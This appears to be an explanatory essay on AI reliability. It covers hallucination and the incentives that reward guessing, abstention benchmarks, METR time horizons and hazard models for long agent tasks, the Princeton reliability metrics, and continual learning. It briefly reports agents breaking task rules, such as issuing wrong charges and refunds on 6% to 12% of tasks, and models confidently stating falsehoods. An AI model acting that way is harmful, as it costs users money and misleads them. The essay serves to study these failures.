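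The idea has been tested in one experiment. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave four leading models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

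| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a company that chose models by accuracy alone would reject it. When the instructions stated the penalty, the version with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty tested, including zero.

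The models were also overconfident. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points and the instructions gave the equivalent confidence threshold, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

The experiment supports half of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues show how much accuracy scores penalize caution, but they don't test whether companies have held back cautious models because of those scores. They also concede a weakness in the proposed fix. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be, so a model that abstains well when given explicit rules might not do so in ordinary use.

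### What the impossibility results prove

Some theorists think no change in incentives could eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* calls it mathematically inevitable and gives several proofs, three of which are central to the argument.

The first proof lists every possible model and every possible question. It then defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. Because the right answers are defined to differ from the models' answers, the proof shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, but not that a model must get some question about the real world wrong.

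The second proof uses a real question, whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Turing showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. A model that always has to answer "stops" or "runs for ever" will therefore be wrong on infinitely many programs.

The third is about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model has to learn each one separately, and the number of training examples it needs grows slightly faster than the number of facts. Halving the permitted error rate quadruples the number of examples needed.

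All three proofs assume that the model has to answer. Without that assumption, an engineer could handle Turing's problem with a tool that runs a program for an hour, reports "stops" if it stops, and otherwise reports "I don't know". The tool would never be wrong, and it would give a definite answer about many programs. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and abstains on everything else.

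The paper's inequality also allows for this, through δ. A model that abstained far more often than the people who wrote its training text would have a large δ, meaning it would be badly calibrated by the formula's definition, and the lower bound on its errors would disappear. Pretraining keeps δ small, so base models must hallucinate, but post-training doesn't have to keep it small.

A system that abstains on every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines the trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions when a system may abstain. Other theorists, whose work Kalai and colleagues summarise, have proved for broad classes of languages that a model which goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. According to OpenAI's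 summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

The theorems limit how many questions a model can answer correctly, but they don't determine how often it gives a false answer, which depends on how often it declines to answer.

### The forecasts of 2023

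Two heads of AI companies predicted in June 2023 that hallucination would soon almost disappear. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, offered to bet him $25,000. According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Marcus then cautioned that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still going wrong 20% of the time.

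Sam Altman of OpenAI said that it would take a year and a half or two years to get hallucination to "a much, much better place", and that by then "we won't still talk about these". O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*, also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who said "This isn't fixable". In her view, language models only ever make things up, and the result is sometimes correct by chance.

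Crovitz, who runs a company that rates news sources and licenses its ratings to AI developers, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. Marcus, in *ChatGPT at age two*, quotes another optimist who would have bet any sum that models could match the error rate of human experts "within months". Marcus himself said in GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023) that GPT-5 would keep hallucinating if it was just a bigger model trained on more data.

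Altman's two years ended in June 2025. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that month that embarrassing errors were still holding back the technology, so people were still talking about them. The other half of his forecast was more accurate, since hallucination rates had fallen substantially from those of early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Marcus was right that GPT-5 would hallucinate, but his condition makes the forecast hard to score because OpenAI had changed the model's training methods as well as its scale.

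Whether Suleyman's forecast was right depends on the questions asked. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment, released in the second half of 2025, were wrong on 28% to 47% of its questions, well above his 20%. But many SimpleQA questions are obscure, such as which years a particular Mexican general was vice-president. The same models might have met his standard on everyday questions. He and Marcus never agreed on a test, so the $25,000 would have been hard to award.

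### Error rates since late 2025

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 hard questions in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention scores zero. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with *t* = 0.5. Overall scores run from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, and that the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

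Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model failed to get right. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*, but it was wrong on only about 41% of all questions, because it got 54% right. The table converts the published figures into shares of all questions. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version, and the GPT-5.5 row comes from *AA-Omniscience* as it stood in April 2026.

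| Model | Date of score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Published or implied hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% |

The share of wrong answers from Google's models fell from about 41% to about 5% in a year, although the questions had become harder. Most of the fall came from abstention. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only slightly more questions right than Gemini 3 Pro did, but it declines to answer or only partly answers more than a third of them. Another new Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%, but its total score is below the top three, so it gets fewer than half of the questions right.

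By this test, Suleyman's 20% has arrived, a year or so late and with many questions unanswered.

Hallucination rates differ widely between developers, and the ranking has changed quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic had the three models with the lowest rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 28%, while the rates for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. A year later, Google had the two lowest rates, and Anthropic's most accurate model had a rate of 69%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April but gave more wrong answers than its rivals and abstained less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles and overall intelligence*.

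These differences partly reflect choices about when a model should answer. Without a penalty for errors, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. With a one-point penalty per error, Carbon wins by 54 to 46, and with a three-point penalty, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. Fable would therefore suit a student playing a quiz, but a pharmacist checking a dose would be better off with Carbon.

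Scale seems to improve a model's knowledge more than its tendency to decline questions it can't answer. Grok 4 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November 2025. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's lead might be due to its size, which Elon Musk put at 3 trillion parameters. Yet Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, had the lowest hallucination rate that year. In September 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, which for a tiny model is probably most of the test.

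All these figures are for models working from memory. Searching the web should help with facts that appear once or never in the training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't change the incentives, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Models still make many errors on tests that give them sources. The FACTS benchmark covers questions about images, questions answered from memory, questions that need a search, and long answers based on supplied documents. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay by arachnemag on a newsletter site, reports that the best model in 2026, GPT-5.5, averaged about 71%. The average doesn't separate abstentions from false statements.

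The same essay describes SciConBench, which has 9,107 questions drawn from Cochrane reviews, the standard summaries of medical evidence. Eight models and research tools drew conclusions from what they found on the web. Depending on the system, between 44% and 84% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The systems date from 2025, and the measure is strict because a single error in a long answer counts against it, but people who use such tools mostly want long answers.

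### Whether ordinary engineering will be enough

Khoja and Hiscott were optimistic because Claude led GPT-5 on SimpleQA. They reasoned that if one company already had methods that worked, others could catch up by routine effort. The Nature experiment makes the gap look smaller than they thought. Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on 30% of the questions, compared with 44% for GPT-5 but only 28% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its advantage was that it abstained on a third of the questions, while the others hardly ever did.

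Google's results since then are better evidence for their view. Its error rate on a hard test fell about eightfold in a year, and nobody has reported that a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models caused the drop. If Kalai and colleagues are right, changing how models are graded should also change how they behave. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its main index, which companies follow closely, and the best score on the test rose from 13 to 44 within a year, before the harder version replaced it. General progress may account for part of that rise.

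Companies have also had good reasons to work on the problem. Crovitz argued in 2023 that AI developers earn much of their money from businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information. Arachnemag notes that unreliability, including hallucinations and fake citations, was the most common worry about AI in Anthropic's survey of 81,000 people. In June 2026, Willison quoted two commentators on a German court ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI summaries of search results. However, Axios reported in 2025 that developers could have done more to limit hallucination but had put speed and scale first.

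The pessimists can reply that the money has been there since 2023 and that leading models still get about 1,300 of 6,000 questions wrong, a 22% error rate, on a test that rewards them for declining to answer. This shows that those models have not closed the gap, but it is weaker evidence that nobody can, given how much progress a competitor has already made on the same test.

Two harder problems remain. The first is that a model can abstain only when something signals that its answer is doubtful. The safeguard in the Nature experiment checks whether two attempts disagree, so it would have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Kalai. It can't catch a mistake the model repeats every time. With the safeguard, the four models were still wrong on 9% to 20% of the questions, and most of those errors must be of this kind. Other methods look for signs of doubt inside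 the network, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such signs exist, so the error rate may fall further.

Long answers are the other problem. A model that is unsure of a birthday can decline to give it, but a model writing a ten-page report has to decide claim by claim what to leave out or mark as doubtful. The arithmetic is the same as for car trips, so a model that gets each claim right 99% of the time would write only 37% of its 100-claim reports without an error. Bender also warned in 2023 that as models improve, the remaining errors will be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. A fabricated court case is easy to look up, but a slightly wrong figure from a real medical study may go unnoticed until someone reads the study.

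Most hallucinations happen without anyone trying to cause them, but people can also provoke them deliberately. In 2023 NewsGuard tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard with false news stories from its own database, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. Under a standard that a model must never state a falsehood, whoever asks and however they ask, the model would have to withstand attackers who keep searching for a prompt that makes it fail. The published benchmarks are less strict because they report an average over a fixed list of questions.

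## Reliability on long tasks

A chatbot that invents a birthday gives one wrong answer, but an agent that misreads a file at step 3 of a 200-step task may base the remaining 197 steps on its mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. It will finish 37% of 100-step tasks but fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. With another nine of reliability, or 99.9% per step, it would finish 61% of the 500-step tasks, so an improvement that is hardly noticeable on short tasks can make long ones possible.

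### Checking, retrying and pass^k

An agent can make the same gain without a better model by checking its work. Suppose the 99% agent tests every step, catches nine in ten of its errors and redoes those steps. About one step in 900 then stays wrong, and the agent finishes 90% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%. A coding agent does this when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries again.

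To recover from mistakes, an agent needs something to check its work against. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, read transcripts of agents' runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It found that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes since a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. They still struggled when they had no feedback on their progress or had to seek out information. An agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions has no reason to stop and check. arachnemag describes a test of whether agents seek missing information, Human-in-Loop-Bench, which removes facts that an agent needs and lets it ask a simulated user for them. With complete instructions, models succeeded on roughly 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 4% to 24% when facts were missing.

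How much retrying helps depends on whether someone can tell which attempts succeeded. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. This is the relevant figure for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs every attempt to succeed, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Researchers use *pass^k* to mean the chance that a system succeeds on the same task in all of *k* attempts. The measure came into use in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers.

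The 41% assumes that the agent has an 80% chance on every task. An agent that always solved four-fifths of the tasks and never solved the rest would also average 80%, but its pass^4 would be 80%. Real agents fall in between. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 solved about 37% of tasks on a single attempt and about 21% on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only 2% on all four, so most of its successes came on tasks that it could do dependably. On TaxBench, a set of tax problems, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on one attempt and 29% on all five. That is almost exactly 0.78⁵, so either every problem was equally hard, which is unlikely, or someone calculated the 29% from the average.

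### The constant-hazard model

METR measures performance on long tasks by the *time horizon*. Skilled people attempt each task in a collection, and METR records how long the successful attempts took. An agent then attempts every task, usually six or eight times, and METR fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the (shorter) length at which it crosses 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at about 4 minutes. These lengths describe how hard a task is rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

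Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of why the curve falls. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human minutes, however far it has got. Failures of this kind follow the same law as radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is:

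$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing one day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for *t*/*h* gives ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, so an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, with each additional nine in the success rate dividing the horizon by about ten.

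One would expect the model to hold if a long task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed and agents rarely recovered from mistakes. When Ord wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which he considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data.

Human success rates did not fit the constant-failure-rate model. About half of people succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts that fewer than 1% would succeed at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. In METR's data, more than 20% did. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that is the figure for four half-lives.) People may be better than AI at fixing their earlier errors. Ord noted another possible explanation, that the figures combine strong and weak workers. Strong workers would account for most successes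 on long tasks, so the average success rate would fall more slowly even if each person failed at a constant rate.

### The case of Claude Opus 4.5

Ord's model soon fit newer agents less well. In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, on the older of its two collections of tasks. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. It also predicts that the agent would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's estimate was 20%.

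One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has understood the problem is past the worst. The analyst Gus Hamilton tested this by adding an exponent to the formula:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^c}$$

With *c* = 1 this is Ord's model, and with *c* below 1 the risk of failure falls over time. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his constant-rate model. But *c* = 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15. A ratio of 0.09 would need a *c* of about 0.48, and Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was no different from those for other agents. Ord wrote that this left him "pretty puzzled".

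Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, while the risk of failure stays constant within each task. Suppose that half of the tasks of any given length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its half-life is 10 hours on the easy ones and 30 minutes on the hard ones, and every task follows Ord's original model. The combined success rate crosses 80% at about 20 minutes and 50% at about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. This rate falls quickly while the agent is failing the hard tasks and slowly once only the easy ones are left. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's fitted curve could always come from a mixture of tasks that each follow Ord's model when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Hamilton's estimates therefore can't show that any agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

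There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ in how reliably a model completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* broke down GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that included its horizon, then about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

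Repeated attempts can test the risk within a task more directly. If the risk of failure stays constant, two successes in a row at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task. Zhao made this comparison with METR's records. For the five leading models in the older collection, two successes in a row were more likely than one success at a task twice as long, which suggests that the risk rises as a task goes on, as it would if errors piled up. In the newer collection, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that tasks of every length have the same mixture of easy and hard ones. Even if the result holds, it may only mean that long tasks are harder for AI than human completion times suggest.

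The fitted curve may account for part of the mismatch. Its shape implies that a model hardly ever fails very short tasks. Models occasionally do, which flattens the whole curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. METR (2026) measured the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Despite the better record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Until March 2026, METR's calculation also contained a mistake that flattened the curves further, and the published figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

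If an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, a company that wants to use it can find out which ones by trying each kind of task a few times. If the failures are scattered, the agent can fail at any kind of task, but checking the results and retrying will work.

### How fast the horizons have grown

The original METR paper found that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively. Growth then sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated about sixfold growth in the nine months since that paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

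| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from the newer collection and include the correction, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, the figures show the 50% horizon growing twelvefold in a year and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, which would mean that models' ability was improving faster than their reliability.

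That reading is probably too strong. In a note, METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve and tested how well each predicted held-out results. Using the same slope for every model worked best, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this beats METR's usual method. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two must grow at the same rate. For Opus 4.6, this method gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 0.19.

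METR's estimates of how much other choices matter are similarly large:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower (0% to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50%) |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most | Lower for most recent models |

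METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these, and its error bars often extend a factor of two in both directions. Measurement is hardest for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. The newer collection has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

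The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human task times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

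Much useful work needs 99% success or better, but the data reveal little about performance at that level. For Opus 4.6, the constant-hazard model implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's fitted curve implies about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, but it expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. Ord considers the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

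METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

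### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

A time horizon combines what an agent can do with how dependably it does it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton tried to isolate dependability. The paper appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, and borrows its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

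The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. They also asked the agents how confident they were, and used a language model to check the τ-bench conversations for broken rules. They summarised the results with twelve metrics in four groups.

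| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Outcomes, choice of actions, order of actions, and cost across repeated attempts | Outcomes vary in all models. Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness (3) | Success with failing tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Close to the maximum for tools and formats. Rewording still harms many models |
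| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both | Confidence matches success much better in recent models. It separates successes from failures better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how serious the breaches are | The newest models break far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are the commonest breach |

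Accuracy rose greatly over the two years, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. All three companies had similar scores. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that better models don't automatically become more reliable, and that developers may have to work on reliability directly. Serious lapses persist even where the trend is good. Citing the paper's appendix, arachnemag reports that GPT-5.5 committed breaches of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

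Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks. They use "robustness" to mean coping with accidents, such as a failed connection or a customer who says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A language model wrote the five rewordings, which were meant to preserve the meaning, and nobody searched for the wording most likely to make the agent fail. The scores therefore measure average-case performance under mild disturbance, and an agent with perfect scores on all twelve metrics could still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

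### Objections to the Princeton result

Rabanser and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. They used only two benchmarks, which are a small sample of the work agents do, and one of them has only 26 tasks. For each benchmark, they used a single piece of software to connect the models to their tools, and other software might change the results. They used a language model to judge safety. They also call their choice of metrics subjective.

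The choice of metrics matters more than that remark suggests. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, where the newest models improved clearly, for the good reason that an average can hide a rare disaster. Two-ninths of the score measure whether an agent takes the same actions at the same cost each time. An auditor would care about that, but most customers want the right result however the agent reaches it. Another two-ninths measure how well an agent handles failing tools and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve.

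The measure of consistent outcomes gives a task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent therefore scores 1 if it always fails or always succeeds, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that begins to solve problems it used to fail loses points at first, and one that improves from 20% to 80% on a task gains nothing, because both rates score 0.36. The measure is right for checking whether a second attempt would turn out like the first, but pass^k is better for forecasting when agents will be dependable, because it rises whenever the success rate does.

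The strongest evidence on the other side is the large growth in 80% horizons, but both findings can be true. By METR's fitted curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed a one-hour task half the time, and Opus 4.6 completes the same task about 82% of the time. As models improve, they go from never completing a given task to sometimes completing it to nearly always completing it, while harder tasks become ones they can sometimes complete. Any fixed benchmark that is hard enough to be interesting will contain many tasks that models complete only sometimes.

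Growth in time horizons can still make progress on reliability look faster than it is. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, a year later, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, but the same curves imply that the failure rate on 15-minute tasks fell only from 20% to about 9%. That is about a third of a nine, so at that pace a further nine would take about three years. This estimate could easily be wrong by a year or more either way, because it relies on only two models and on the part of METR's curve that fits worst.

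arachnemag expects the problem to last. On ordinary benchmarks, success tends to rise steadily only when computing power grows exponentially, and financing and electricity may soon slow that growth. But arachnemag also admits that nobody has measured how reliability responds to scale, and that no one can forecast it with real confidence.

### Agents in real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that marks the answers, and most jobs have neither. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarises figures OpenAI has published for its own researchers' work. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring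 training runs and 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

These rates are much lower than METR's. Its curve for Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, implies about 70% success on a three-hour task. The two figures involve different companies, and OpenAI's standard is strict, since a task counts as failed if a person makes even one correction. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap reflects the messiness of real work and is widening. By his account, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But by OpenAI's own numbers, success on the longest tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

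Most businesses haven't waited for agents that can do long tasks reliably. In an early 2026 study by Pan and co-authors, cited by arachnemag, 68% of companies' deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time.

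## Continual learning

The agents that companies deploy today usually hand over to a person within a few steps. That person may correct the same mistake every day, because the agent's work does not change its network. Continual learning would remove that burden, but it requires a model to improve from experience while keeping its earlier skills. Either is easy alone, since a model keeps its skills if it never changes and usually gets better at recent work by training on it. Researchers have struggled for decades to achieve both at once.

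### Why new training erases old skills

All of a neural network's knowledge is spread across the same weights, and training on anything new changes them.

A network with only two weights can lose an old answer when it learns a new one. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose both weights are 1, and the network has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. An engineer then trains it only on a new example, in which the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, gradient descent leaves the second weight at 1 and raises the first from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 for (1, 1). Training on both examples together would have found the weights 3 and −1, which give both correct answers.

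The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it lost the first skill while learning the second. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It was described 24 years before adversarial examples were discovered, and Transformer reports that it is just as inevitable in large language models as in the early toy networks. In November 2026, *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* still called it a persistent challenge.

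The long history of work on continual learning is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because engineers have always been able to avoid the problem by mixing old data with new and retraining. This stops working when there is too much data to keep or when retraining is too expensive to repeat every week.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains how learning from one piece of text changes a model's other predictions. Some changes help, while others do harm, either by sharply disrupting particular predictions or by adding up slowly over many updates. Over longer periods, the updates also weaken the signals that drive later learning, so a model that keeps training can get worse at both learning and remembering.

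Researchers measure forgetting by testing a network on each task just after it learns that task, then again after it has learned all the others. *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (2026) uses this method. For example, if a network scores 80%, 75% and 85% on three tasks as it learns them, and 40%, 55% and 85% at the end, its average has fallen from 80% to 60%, so its forgetting is 20 percentage points. A negative result would mean that later training had improved the earlier skills.

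### Keeping everything in the context

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to keep the weights fixed. A language model can use any text in its *context window*, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. If that text includes earlier attempts and corrections, the model often does better on the next attempt. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing an essay with a model passage by passage. The model's first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, the next ones were good. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his taste.

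A longer window would postpone the loss. Companies measure windows in *tokens*, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and the largest windows hold about a million. If an employee reads and hears 20,000 words a working day, which is a guess, a million tokens would cover less than two months.

Models also use long contexts badly. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 kinds of office task and varied only the amount of surrounding material. In one task, the agent collects final exam dates from course pages and emails and puts them in a spreadsheet. Adding courses and irrelevant emails gives the agent more to read but doesn't change the job. The table shows the share of tasks that three models completed.

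| Model | Context window (tokens) | 8,000 tokens of material | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

The fall from 96% to 14.7% is partly due to the size of Claude's context window, which can't hold 256,000 tokens. Even at 128,000, its runs averaged 433,000 tokens because it went back for material that had dropped out of the window. Window size doesn't explain Gemini's decline, since its runs at 128,000 averaged about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of what its window holds. It still completed only a third as many tasks as it did with little material.

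Some of the errors in the transcripts look very human. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that matched, and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

Better software recovered some of the loss. Letting GPT-5.2 write a short program to go through the material and return only the result raised its score at 128,000 tokens from 38.7% to 49.3%. Claude also scored 49.3% with Anthropic's version of this tool, but a fuller set of Anthropic's agent software lowered its score to 26.7%.

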